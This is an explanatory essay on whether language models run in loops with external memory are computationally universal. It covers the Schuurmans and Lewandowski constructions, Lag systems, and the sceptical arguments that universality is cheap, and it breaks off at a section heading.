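# Whether language models with external memory could develop general-purpose internal computation

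## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. On its own, it handles a limited amount of text at a time and keeps nothing afterwards. Developers often put the model in a loop, where an ordinary program sends it a prompt, saves its output, and later copies some of the saved text into a new prompt. Researchers disagree about whether such a loop amounts to a general-purpose computer, and about whether the model inside it has learned anything like a computer's machinery for carrying out instructions. They disagree partly because the word "general-purpose" covers several different claims.

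### The loop and the model inside it

Suppose a language model has to list every character in a novel that is too long for it to read at once. The first prompt contains an instruction and chapter one, and the model writes a list of names. The loop code, an ordinary program that runs the procedure, saves that list in a file. It then builds a second prompt from the same instruction, the saved list and chapter two. The model writes a longer list, the loop code saves it over the old one, and the process repeats until the end of the book.

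The file is the external memory, which is storage outside the model that the loop can write to and read back. The context manager is the fixed rule in the loop code that determines what goes into each prompt and what stays in storage. The crude rule here keeps the latest list and drops everything else. It would fail on a novel with so many characters that the list didn't fit in a prompt.

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can read in one pass. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gives 4,096 tokens as an example. *What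 Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues), a survey of the theory, cites 128,000 for the later GPT-4 Turbo.

A language model produces each token with a forward pass. The text enters as a sequence of vectors, each layer of the network transforms them, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, which vary with the text while the weights stay fixed. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the next forward pass begins. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same output. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which makes it much harder to prove anything about a long computation.

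A frozen model keeps no state between separate calls, so anything from step 3 that is still available at step 500 is text that the loop code saved.

### What memory adds to a fixed set of rules

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and a fixed table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. This is enough for some tasks that seem to need unlimited counting. Harvey Mudd College's *Nonregular Languages*, a page of course notes, gives the example of checking whether the length of a string is a multiple of three. Three states are enough because the machine only has to track the remainder when the length so far is divided by three.

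Checking whether two halves of a string match is different. Take a string of 0s and 1s, then a # sign, then another string of 0s and 1s, and ask whether the two strings are the same. Suppose that an automaton ends up in the same state after reading 010 as after reading 011. If the rest of the input is #010, the automaton must then give the same verdict in both cases, and one of the verdicts is wrong. So every possible first half needs a state of its own: 8 states for halves of three digits, 1,024 for ten, 2^n for n. Whatever number of states the designer picks, a long enough input defeats it. (The Harvey Mudd notes run this argument on palindromes, where it works the same way.)

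A Turing machine also has a fixed number of states, but it adds a tape, divided into squares, that never runs out. A head sits over one square. At each step the machine looks up its current state q and the symbol σ under the head, and the table supplies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state:

f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′), where m is one square left or one square right.

Bacon's lecture notes *Turing Machines* (University of Washington) describe such a machine for the matching task. It crosses off the first digit, moves right past the # sign, checks that the first remaining digit there is the same, crosses that off too, and goes back for the next one. Starting from 010#010, the tape becomes x10#x10, then xx0#xx0, then xxx#xxx, and the machine accepts after about thirty steps. It has ten states, counting the two in which it stops. The same ten states would work for halves a million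 digits long, because the tape serves as the memory and the states only track which part of the routine is under way.

Schuurmans points out that a deterministic language model that conditions on text of bounded length is, on its own, formally equivalent to a finite automaton. A window of N tokens from a vocabulary of V can hold only V^N different full-length texts, a huge but fixed number. With the loop added, the model can run the matching machine from prompts that each contain only the rule table, the current state and one symbol from the tape. The model outputs a new symbol, a direction and a new state, and the loop code updates the store. Because the tape is kept in the store, it can grow far beyond what the window could hold.

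Real storage is finite, so every physical computer is strictly a finite automaton, but a theory that treats them all this way loses most of its useful distinctions. Strobl and colleagues note that fixing a maximum string length makes every formal language finite and many classes of problem identical. They add that the maximum length in practice keeps growing, and that some limits appear even at modest lengths. For example, there are theoretical reasons to think that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and in experiments they fail to learn this on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

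The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* distinguishes what is computable in theory from what is computable in practice, since some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A claim about what a loop "can compute" therefore assumes that the loop has as much memory and time as the job takes.

### Universal machines and the Church-Turing thesis

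Bacon's machine does one job, but a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine described on its tape. It has a finite set of rules and an unbounded tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), it has two parts, a memory that stores instructions and data together and a control mechanism that reads and carries out the instructions. Nearly every modern computer has this design. The control mechanism can be very small. The universal machine in Schuurmans's proof, designed by the computer scientists Neary and Woods, has 15 states and 2 symbols, so its rule table has 30 entries.

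The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and could in principle be worked through by a person with pencil and paper, using no insight. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because "effective" is an informal notion, but Church and Turing independently arrived at very different formal definitions that turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Some well-defined problems have no effective method. Both men argued in 1936 that no such method can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable.

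If the Church-Turing thesis holds, a loop that can run one universal Turing machine can compute anything computable. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) argue in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that anyone who accepts that a computer could reason, however one defines reasoning, must accept that any universal machine could. The inference is sound, but computability concerns only which results a system can reach, and much of the dispute over language models is about how they reach them.

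### Three claims behind "general-purpose"

The claim with the firmest proofs is that the whole loop of model, loop code and memory can compute anything computable. This property is called universality, and a finite check can establish it. Schuurmans used a method known as proof by simulation, testing a model on 29 prompts that cover the rule table of one universal machine. If a deterministic model applies each rule correctly, it will also apply any sequence of them correctly.

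Another claim, about the model's behaviour, is that it can follow any program it is given. In practice, models do this to varying degrees. Lewandowski and colleagues use "programmability" to mean how easy it is to find a prompt that makes a model carry out a wanted computation. No finite set of tests can fully establish the claim, because there are infinitely many possible programs.

The most demanding claim is that the model contains a learned interpreter. In ordinary computing, an interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out one at a time. A learned interpreter would be machinery inside the model, reused across programs, that reads an instruction and its operands and produces the next state. The alternative is case-by-case behaviour, in which the model gets the right output from memorised answers or narrow rules that do not carry over to new programs.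 Asked for the value of x after "set x to 7, then add 5 to x", either kind of model may answer 12. Unfamiliar operations or a causal intervention would show the difference. For example, a researcher might change the activations that seem to represent the 5 to what they would be for a 6, and check whether the answer becomes 13.

A system can be universal without a learned interpreter. If a lookup table with the universal machine's 30 entries replaced the language model in Schuurmans's loop, the loop would still compute everything it computed before. But the table could not follow instructions in any broad sense. It has no entry for "swap these two words", for example. The loop does run programs, but it interprets them over a great many cycles, using a scheme that Neary and Woods worked out in advance. Each cycle only requires looking up one line in the table.

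Lewandowski and colleagues took networks with random weights and kept them frozen. They then trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate between the symbols of a universal rule system and inputs that the random network happened to respond to correctly. For networks above a certain size, this worked on all 1,857 rules of the system. The resulting loop is universal, and training cannot have put an interpreter into the network because the network was never trained. It is unclear how much of this result depends on the trained encoder and decoder. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training does not create a model's computational power but makes it easier to reach through ordinary language.

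The independence also holds in the other direction. A model might contain an excellent interpreter but run in a loop whose context manager keeps only the last page of text. Because its memory is bounded, that loop is a finite automaton, however good the model is.

### Two senses of "develop"

"Could develop" may mean that training would produce general-purpose computation in the model. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and an interpreter might be one of the structures that result. Evidence for this would come from the model's performance on programs unlike those in its training data and from what researchers find in its activations.

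The phrase may also mean that a frozen model builds up the structure in its external memory while it runs. The model writes a procedure, the loop code saves it, a later prompt includes it, and the model follows it. This is similar to installing software on a computer, which lets the machine do more without changing the processor. The evidence would be that the loop can do tasks after many cycles that it could not do at the start, and that it loses this ability when someone deletes the saved text.

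Development in memory depends on the model already being programmable, since a saved procedure is useless if the model cannot follow it. It also matters who wrote the program. In Schuurmans's construction, a person wrote the prompts and put them in memory before the loop started, so nothing developed in either sense.

### The main positions

Schuurmans and Lewandowski and colleagues hold that a frozen model in a loop is already a general-purpose computer. They attribute a model's failures at planning or arithmetic, in principle, to the prompt rather than to any limit on what the model can compute. Sceptics accept the proofs but argue that if a short table or an untrained network can do the same job, universality is easy to achieve and reveals little about what a model has learned. Others argue that the context manager's rules for keeping and discarding text determine what the loop can compute,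 whichever model is inside it.

People also disagree about the role of training. Optimists expect a model trained on enough varied programs to learn a reusable interpreter, because one mechanism that covers every case is more efficient than a separate rule for each. Doubters expect the model to accumulate narrow rules that fail on unfamiliar instructions. Others focus on the memory instead of the weights and think a frozen model could write, store and improve its own programs as it runs.

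## The case that a frozen model in a loop is already a general-purpose computer

The proofs behind this position use released models with their trained weights unchanged. Earlier universality proofs for neural networks, such as Siegelmann and Sontag's for recurrent networks, relied on weights chosen to suit the proof, typically with very high or unlimited precision. Schuurmans instead took Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and wrote a set of prompts and a short Python program around it. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) then removed most of the Python.

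### The machine to imitate

For his proof by simulation, Schuurmans used Neary and Woods's universal machine U15,2. It has 15 states, labeled A to O, and 2 tape symbols, 0 and 1, with 0 also serving as the blank. The machine starts in state A and halts if it reads a 1 in state J. A small machine helps because someone has to check the model on every rule. No known universal machine has fewer states without having more symbols, or fewer symbols without having more states.

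An earlier version of the work used Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton. Rule 110 is weakly universal, meaning it can simulate an arbitrary Turing machine only if an endless repeating pattern fills the memory at the start. Schuurmans found U15,2 more convincing because it needs only a finite stretch of starting text.

This is the whole machine. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

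| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, right, B | 1, right, A |
| B | 1, right, C | 1, right, A |
| C | 0, left, G | 0, left, E |
| D | 0, left, F | 1, left, E |
| E | 1, right, A | 1, left, D |
| F | 1, left, D | 1, left, D |
| G | 0, left, H | 1, left, G |
| H | 1, left, I | 1, left, G |
| I | 0, right, A | 1, left, J |
| J | 1, left, K | halt |
| K | 0, right, L | 1, right, N |
| L | 0, right, M | 1, right, L |
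| M | 0, left, B | 1, right, L |
| N | 0, left, C | 0, right, O |
| O | 0, right, N | 1, right, N |

(The table printed in 2023 has the head moving right when state G reads a 0. That looks like a misprint, because the prompt for state G moves it left, and so does the table that Schuurmans and colleagues printed in 2024.)

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape, with its head on square 10. It reads 0, writes 0, moves right to square 11 and goes to state B. There it reads 0, writes 1, moves right to square 12 and goes to state C. It reads 0, writes 0, moves left to square 11 and goes to state G. Now it reads the 1 it wrote two steps earlier. A blank tape contains no program, so this run computes nothing useful.

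### One cycle of the loop

The external memory in the 2023 construction is a dictionary in the programmer's sense, a store that returns a value when given a name. It holds the contents of each tape square under the square's number, and the entry `i` holds the number of the square where the head is. Fifteen entries, named A to O, each hold the instruction text for one state. The entry `op` holds the next of these texts, as the instruction register does in a physical processor. Schuurmans describes the arrangement as a stored-instruction computer with the model in place of the processor.

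At one step, the machine is in state B on square 11. The loop code first fetches the text in `op`, which is the instruction for B. It then fills the gaps in that text, each marked with an @ sign, from memory. `@[boot]` stands for thirteen worked examples of how assignments and if-then statements behave. `@[@[i]]` stands for the symbol under the head. To fill it, the loop code replaces the inner `@[i]` with 11, then looks up entry 11. Nothing has been written to that square yet, so the loop code fills in the blank symbol, 0.

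The model receives the thirteen examples followed by three lines. The first line sets a variable called `result` to the string `op="%[C]" %[i]="1" i+=1`. The second begins `if 0==1 then` and would change `result` to the string the machine would need if it had read a 1. The third line is `$result`, and in the examples the variable's value always follows it. Since 0 does not equal 1, the right continuation is the original string, and Flan-U-PaLM produces it.

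The loop code then turns this output into changes in memory. It replaces `%[C]` with the instruction text for state C, and `%[i]` with 11. A pattern matcher finds the two assignments and carries them out, so that `op` now holds the text for C and square 11 holds a 1. Another pattern matcher finds `i+=1` and raises the head position to 12. These are the write, state change and move that U15,2 prescribes for reading a 0 in state B. The next cycle starts from the text for C. The loop ends when `op` contains the word `halt`.

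### Why 29 checks cover every computation

The model never receives the tape, which may be millions of squares long. Each prompt depends only on the current state and the symbol under the head, so there are only 30 possible combinations, however long the run. In state F, the machine does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the instruction for that state omits the symbol, and the number of different prompts falls to 29. Schuurmans set the model to greedy decoding, sent it all 29 prompts and got the required string each time.

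The rest is a proof by induction. Before the first cycle, the memory holds the same tape, head position and state as the machine. Suppose the two still match before cycle k. The prompt for that cycle is one of the 29, so Schuurmans has already checked the model's output, and the loop code makes the changes that the output specifies. Memory and machine therefore match before cycle k + 1, and so before every cycle. A finite test can serve as a proof here because the 29 prompts are the only ones possible, whereas an ordinary benchmark only samples from an unlimited set of questions.

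The model has to be deterministic, because a single wrong answer in a million cycles would make the loop diverge from the computer it simulates, and nothing in the loop would detect the error.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its answers. Thirteen of the 29 prompts end with the same lines as a worked example earlier in the prompt, so the model only has to copy that example's answer. The other sixteen, which include every case for states E, G and H, require the model to apply the pattern from the examples to a new combination of strings.

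Schuurmans reports that the model's behaviour was brittle and that he did not succeed with every model he considered. The prompts apparently had to be very compact. Conditionals gave the most trouble. He could not get reliable output from if-then-else statements, so each instruction sets a default and then overrides it with a bare if-then. U6,4, a universal machine with fewer states but more symbols, would have required three conditionals per state, and he could only make that work by adding states. He expected better models to ease these difficulties.

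A proof of universality needs only one set of prompts that works, and Schuurmans found one, so the model's inability to handle "else" does not undermine the proof. His difficulties are evidence about how easily the model can be programmed, which is a separate question from whether it is universal.

### How much of the work the loop code does

A sceptic can object that the model does only a small part of the work in each cycle, choosing between two strings it is given. The Python loop code finds the right square by number, fetches the right instruction and tracks the head's position with an integer that can grow without limit and that the model never handles.

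Schuurmans anticipated the objection and restricted the loop code to operations that a finite automaton could perform. These include simple pattern matching and adding 1 to a number of any length. Getting from 1,299 to 1,300 means working left from the last digit and remembering only whether there is a 1 to carry, which takes two states. Filling gaps nested to arbitrary depth would need more than a finite automaton, but his prompts nest them only two deep, and an automaton can handle any fixed depth. This treats the digits of `i` as part of the memory, like the tape, and everything that acts on the memory is finite-state.

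The reply is right about the parsing, but it doesn't settle the objection, because a Turing machine is itself a finite-state controller attached to an unlimited memory. The same Python could run U15,2 with the language model replaced by a program that repeats its input unchanged. The memory would hold the outcome for state B reading 0 under the name B0, the outcome for reading 1 under B1, and likewise for the other states. The instruction for B would be `@[B@[@[i]]]`. The gap-filling routine would replace `@[@[i]]` with the symbol under the head, giving `@[B0]` or `@[B1]`, and then replace that with the stored outcome. The gaps would be nested three deep, which is still a fixed depth.

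In Schuurmans's loop, the model makes the choice, and the loop would fail without it, but the surrounding code was powerful enough to make the choice itself. Schuurmans and colleagues later conceded much of this, writing that the external parsers take over some of the computation from the model and that this weakens the 2023 result.

Defenders still have a good argument that the loop as a whole is a general-purpose computer. An ordinary processor also does very little in a single instruction, such as adding two numbers or copying a value from one place to another. A laptop can run any program only because its processor works together with stored instructions and a memory. Anyone who calls the laptop a general-purpose computer on those grounds should say the same of the loop. In *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, Garrison (2024) claims to prove that universal computation requires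 only that a system keep building on its own earlier state and have reliable access to its history. On that view, the loop's heavy dependence on memory doesn't count against it, because every universal system depends on memory in this way.

### Putting the memory into the text

In the 2024 construction, the model reads from the front of a single string of symbols and writes at the end. The construction does not use the parsers, the counter or the named entries.

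A system that works in this way is a Lag system, which Wang introduced in 1963. Each of its rules has the form

x₁…x_N → y.

At each step, the system matches the first N symbols of its string against the rules, appends the matching rule's output, y, to the end, and deletes only the first symbol. In the simplest example, N = 1 and each symbol's rule outputs that same symbol, so abcd becomes bcda, then cdab, then dabc, then abcd again. The string acts as a circular queue. Each symbol repeatedly returns to the front, so a window of fixed width can work through a memory of any length.

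Schuurmans and colleagues show that a deterministic model reading N tokens at a time this way can do no more than a Lag system with the same N, because one can write a rule for each possible window of text. Their main task is to show that a Lag system with N = 2 can run any Turing machine. Wang had already proved Lag systems universal through a different kind of machine. The new proof starts directly from Turing machines so that it can use small ones like U15,2.

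Each symbol in the string is a triple. One part holds the content of a tape square. Another holds the machine's state and is blank except at the head's square, so a single mark records both the state and the head's position. This mark replaces `op` and `i`. The remaining part holds signals for moving the mark.

Moving the mark left is easy. Write it as an asterisk, and let a symbol go to the back with the asterisk if its right-hand neighbour has it, and without the asterisk otherwise:

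a b c\* d → b c\* d a → c\* d a b\* → d a b\* c

The letters are still in the order a, b, c, d around the circle, but the mark has moved from c to b. In the full construction, one leftward move of the Turing machine takes 2n steps on a string of n symbols.

Moving right is much harder, because the system can change the first symbol based on the second but not the reverse. When c is at the front, the system reads its neighbour d but doesn't change it, and by the time d reaches the front, c has gone to the back. Information from c can therefore reach d only by travelling left around the whole circle. The mark would get there on its own, since n − 1 moves left around a circle of n places equal one move right, but nothing in the string would then make it stop.

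The solution uses two circulating signals, which Schuurmans and colleagues compare to the second and minute hands of a clock. The fast signal moves one place left every n − 1 steps, so a full circuit takes n(n − 1) steps. The slow signal moves one place left for each circuit of the fast one. A stationary mark records the head's old position. After about n − 1 circuits of the fast signal, the slow signal arrives just to the right of the mark, which triggers a final signal that fixes the head in its new place.

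One rightward move on a string of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, each a separate call to the model. For 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls, compared with 200 for a leftward move. For 1,000 symbols, it is almost a billion. The number of calls doesn't affect what the system can compute in principle, but it makes running programs this way impractical.

The string also has to be able to grow. A # sign marks the end of the tape, and when the head reaches it, a special rule appends a blank and a new # instead of a single symbol. Without such rules, every step would delete one symbol and add one, so the string would never get longer. The system would then be a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine confined to the squares that its input occupies, which cannot solve some computable problems. So the system can be universal only if the model can give answers of different lengths. Language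 models ordinarily do this by producing a stop token when an answer is complete.

### Checking the rules on released models

Applied to U15,2, the method gives a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Sixteen rules append two symbols and the rest append one. Schuurmans and colleagues tested Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 on all of the rules. They gave each symbol a two-token code and put copies of the entire rule set into a system prompt. Each call to the model contained this fixed prompt, followed by the next two symbols in the string. Under greedy decoding, the model gave the right answer for every rule.

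Lewandowski and colleagues later brought the system down to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and stated the method as a theorem that applies to any language model M. Let E be a code that writes each symbol as a string of tokens, and let D be a decoder that always recovers the symbol, so that D(E(s)) = s. Let S be a system prompt and h the stop symbol. Suppose that for every rule s₁s₂ → t

M(S E(s₁) E(s₂)) = E(t) E(h),

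and that the same holds, with two symbols before the stop, for the 14 rules that append two. Then the model in its loop reproduces the universal Lag system on every input. The induction works as it did in 2023, since each correct answer carries the encoded string from one correct stage to the next. The theorem allows S to be empty, which leaves all the adapting to the code, and the result for untrained networks uses this option.

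Under the theorem, we can prove that a particular model is universal by finding a prompt and a code that pass 1,857 tests. If a prompt fails, that doesn't prove that the model isn't universal, because another prompt might pass.

The group first passed these tests with a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google has since deprecated that model, so outsiders can no longer repeat the check. This weakness is peculiar to proofs by simulation, because readers can check the induction on paper but need the model itself to check the premise, which is a record of what the model did. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore repeated the work on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights Meta has released. An automated search produced the system prompt by starting from a description of the task in ordinary language and revising it according to which rules the model had got wrong. With the final prompt, the model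 executed all 1,857 rules correctly. The group promises to publish the prompt and the verification script.

### What still lies outside the model

Schuurmans and colleagues present their result as universal computation by an unaided language model. But something still has to store the string, place the system prompt before the next two symbols and append each answer to the end of the string. Once the string is longer than the context window, it is external memory, and whatever does the prompting and appending is loop code.

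This loop code, however, is far simpler than the Python of 2023, so the earlier objection is much weaker. If a program that only repeated its input replaced the model, the system could only copy symbols from the front of the string to the back. Every other change to the string comes from the model. People wrote the rules for those changes into the system prompt, and the model has to find the line that matches the two symbols and reproduce its right-hand side.

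The placement of each new token is also unusual. Normally a model's next token goes directly after the text it has just read, which is the position it was trained to predict. In the Lag system, the token goes to the end of a string that may extend thousands of symbols beyond the window. Schuurmans and colleagues grant that this may seem peculiar, but the proof requires it. If each token went directly after the window, the next output would depend only on the last N tokens, and the system would be a finite automaton again.

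They conclude that the Gemini model, as released, is already a general-purpose computer, and they expect that almost all current large language models are too, though they had not tested others. In their view, a language model is ultimately as powerful as a conventional computer, and people can express what they want done far better with it.

The two halves of that view rest on different evidence. The proofs cover a program that someone has translated into the code of U15,2 and runs through a fixed list of prompts, which can take up to a billion calls to move the head once. The better interface comes from using the model differently, by asking it for something in English. Nearly every prompt is then new, so passing 1,857 tests doesn't guarantee how the model will respond.

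## The case that universality comes cheaply and shows little about what was learned

Llama-4 gave the right answer for all 1,857 rules of the universal Lag system, which makes its loop a general-purpose computer. But if a network with random weights can pass the same test, passing it is no evidence that training put anything useful into Llama-4. In a 2025 conference talk, *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans claimed that decoding supports universal computation even without pre-training. He, Lewandowski and Machado published the experiment in January 2026.

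### Untrained networks that pass the test

Lewandowski and colleagues used three kinds of network, all with random, untrained starting weights. The attention network has eight heads and works like the core of a transformer, where each position in the input draws information from other positions. The recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a state forward. The "meta network" is a small linear network that adjusts its own weights slightly after each item it reads, then resets them before the next input. Its weights are therefore frozen only between inputs and act as its working state while it reads.

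These networks have no vocabulary. They take in and produce vectors, so each of the Lag system's 249 symbols needs a vector to represent it. Lewandowski and colleagues trained an encoder, a separate network that assigns these vectors, and a decoder that turns vectors back into symbols. The resulting list of vectors, called the codebook, needs one extra vector for the stop symbol.

For a rule ab → c, the vectors for a and b go into the random network, which produces another vector. This vector will almost never match a codebook vector exactly, so the procedure rounds it to the nearest one. The output is correct if that is the vector for c. The network must then produce a vector that rounds to the stop symbol. Fourteen of the 1,857 rules append two symbols before the stop and the rest append one, so the full set requires 3,728 correct outputs (calculated from the rule counts). When some outputs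 are wrong, training adjusts the encoder and decoder, which moves the vectors, but leaves the random network unchanged. Each update used all the rules.

The group tried 30 random initialisations of each architecture and allowed at most 20,000 updates per run. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that satisfied all the rules, some after about 1,000 updates. Some architectures also succeeded with shorter vectors. Each of these networks is universal when it runs in its loop, by the same induction as for Llama-4.

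Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that universality does not come from training, the training data or any particular architecture. In their view, training instead improves programmability, since an untrained network responds only to a codebook constructed for it.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that universality can't explain why trained models are good at anything, because a random network with the same memory is just as universal and can't answer a question in English. This is a problem for Garrison, who suggests that recent advances in AI may owe less to sophisticated architectures and alignment techniques than to the principle that memory makes computation universal.

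### Where the rules are

Llama-4's system prompt contained the whole rule set as text. The untrained networks had no prompt, so the rules could enter the loop only through the codebook.

The codebook has more than enough room for the rules. Its 249 symbols have 64 numbers each, which gives 15,936 adjustable values, or 16,000 with the stop symbol. At 32 bits per number, that is about 510,000 bits, while listing the output of every rule in a fixed order would take about 15,000 bits. The query, key and value matrices of one attention layer of this width hold 12,288 random numbers, so the fitted part of the system is about as large as one layer of the unfitted part.

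The codebook has room for the rules, but that doesn't prove that it alone stores them. Each symbol has one fixed vector, whatever its neighbour, so the codebook cannot by itself make an output depend on two symbols at once. The random network combines the vectors in an arbitrary way, and training searches for vectors that make this combination produce the right output. The codebook and that particular set of random weights therefore encode the rules together, and the same codebook would almost certainly fail with another set.

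Lewandowski and colleagues found that each architecture had to exceed a minimum size. A single setting controls both the width of the network and the length of the vectors, so a smaller network also has a smaller codebook, with 3,984 values at length 16. A run might fail because the network has too little computing power or because the codebook has too few values, so the minimum alone doesn't show how much computing power the network needs. But the minimum differs between architectures, so the network has some effect.

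The test also used the same rules as the training, which is enough for a proof by simulation because no other rules will ever come up. Of the 62,001 possible pairs of symbols, 60,144 have no rule, and the network may do anything on those. But the design doesn't check whether a codebook fitted to 1,800 of the rules would get the other 57 right, so we can't tell from the result whether it reflects a general pattern or a memorised list.

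Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze transformers with random weights and trained only the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. With two hidden layers, these models got perfect test accuracy on four algorithmic tasks in all ten initialisations, and sometimes did better than fully trained recurrent networks. Their attention patterns resembled those of fully trained transformers. Training the input and output layers can therefore draw some useful structure out of random weights. But random transformers with tuned prompts can also memorise finite datasets, according to a finding by Wang and Lin cited in Hsu and Lai (2026), *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*.

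### Smaller things that also pass

The lookup table that could replace the model in the 2023 loop needs only 29 rows, each of which pairs a prompt with the string that the model returned. Four of them would be:

| Prompt | Stored output |
|---|---|
| Instruction A, square holds 0 | `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1` |
| Instruction A, square holds 1 | `op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1` |
| Instruction F, either symbol | `op="%[D]" %[i]="1" i-=1` |
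| Instruction J, square holds 1 | `op="halt"` |

The stored outputs total fewer than 800 characters. The proof depends only on the 29 outputs being correct, so it would hold equally well without Flan-U-PaLM's 540 billion weights.

Rule 110, the cellular automaton that Schuurmans considered and dropped, is smaller still. It is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour:

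111 → 0, 110 → 1, 101 → 1, 100 → 0, 011 → 1, 010 → 1, 001 → 1, 000 → 0.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton that updates a row of 0s and 1s, and eight binary digits specify the whole rule. Under it, a single 1 among 0s becomes 11, then 111, then 1101, then 11111. Nobody would say that Rule 110 has learned anything, yet Cook proved in 2004 that it can simulate any Turing machine, given a suitable starting row. All the difficulty is in constructing that row, which is infinitely long and has to encode the program.

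An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous few words, using a table of how often each sequence occurred in some body of text. Sceptics who call language models "stochastic parrots" often have something like this in mind. A Lag system's rules are also a table that predicts the next symbol from the previous few. The longest case is a stop symbol that follows two symbols read and two written, so an n-gram model with n = 5 could hold every rule. In the loop that Lewandowski and colleagues use, where each output goes to the end of the string, that model would be universal. It could add integers of any length, though extremely slowly. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that an n-gram model with a fixed n cannot add two arbitrary integers, which is true when the model runs in the usual way. The universality proofs can't refute the comparison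 with parrots, because an n-gram model can be universal too.

In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) conclude that language models are computers that "have learned their own operating system". They describe an "associative Turing machine", which repeatedly queries a memory by content and uses the result to update its state, and they match its parts to those of a transformer. They also cite a theorem that attention-based architectures can solve any problem a standard computer can, given enough time and memory. But a theorem about an architecture establishes what it can do with suitable weights or inputs, not which weights training finds. The untrained attention networks are universal without having learned any operating system. Poggio and Buchet may be right about what training produces, but they would need evidence from trained models.

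### Whether every failure is a failure of prompting

Lewandowski and colleagues list published findings that language models cannot plan, reason logically or mathematically, or correct their own errors without outside feedback. Universality guarantees that every computable behaviour has a prompt that produces it, so they argue that one can in principle blame any such failure on the prompt.

If a model plans delivery routes badly when asked in English, the universality proof still guarantees that some prompt would produce correct routes. To create that prompt, a programmer would write a route-planning program, translate it into the code of U15,2 and load it into the string. The model would then look up one rule after another, perhaps for too long to be useful. The programmer would have done the planning in advance. The proof shows that the model has no inherent inability to plan routes, which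 is equally true of a laptop with no route-planning software. It doesn't show how well the model plans when asked.

The guarantee also applies only to the extended loop, in which the string can grow without limit. A model that answers within a single context window is a finite automaton, so its failure on a test could reflect a real limit of the system tested.

Hsu and Lai's main theorem shows how much a prompt may have to contain. They prove that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input, and these vectors need not correspond to any words. The construction starts with n sample points, x₁ to xₙ, and the function's value yᵢ at each. For a new input x, the prompted network approximately computes

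f(x) ≈ Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²).

This is a weighted average of the known values. Sample points closer to x get more weight, and h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Each vector in the prompt carries one sample point and its value. So the prompt exists, but whoever writes it must already know the function at n points, and the network estimates the function's values elsewhere.

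High precision can also require a very long prompt. Hsu and Lai's error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of vectors in the prompt. The exponent depends on α, which is at most 1 and measures how well behaved the function is, and on d, the intrinsic dimension of the set of possible inputs. For points on a curved surface, d is 2, however many coordinates describe each point. With α = 1 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as many vectors.

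Finding a prompt made of words is also harder because words are discrete. The vectors of a soft prompt can vary continuously, and Hsu and Lai obtain them by solving linear equations. A prompt made of words can't be improved through small continuous changes, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The automated search that produced Llama-4's prompt could check its results against all 1,857 right answers, which aren't available for an open problem. Universality makes checking even harder, because no method can determine, for every program on a universal machine, whether it will ever stop.

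Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including that the required prompt may be a long sequence with little structure, that automated searches often need labelled data, and that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice. They propose making models more programmable. In their view, post-training shifts prompt engineering away from the user, and reasoning models learn to search for better prompts as they write intermediate steps.

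If a good model is supposed to turn a clear request into whatever instructions it needs, then a model that fails on a clear request has failed at its own part of the job. This undermines the explanation that prompting caused the failures, because even a failure of prompting would be a weakness in what the model learned.

Guerzhoy classifies sceptical arguments by whether they claim that human-level language is uncomputable or takes too long to compute, that language models lack the capacity to represent what it requires, or that they cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. (Other critics deny that it is a computational process at all.) Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments are really about learning. For example, when Yann LeCun argues that language models lack world models, Guerzhoy takes the issue to be whether a model could learn one from text, since a large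 enough network could represent one. Universality addresses the objection that the loop lacks computational capacity, but an experiment without training cannot answer an objection about what training achieves.

### When a system counts as running a computation

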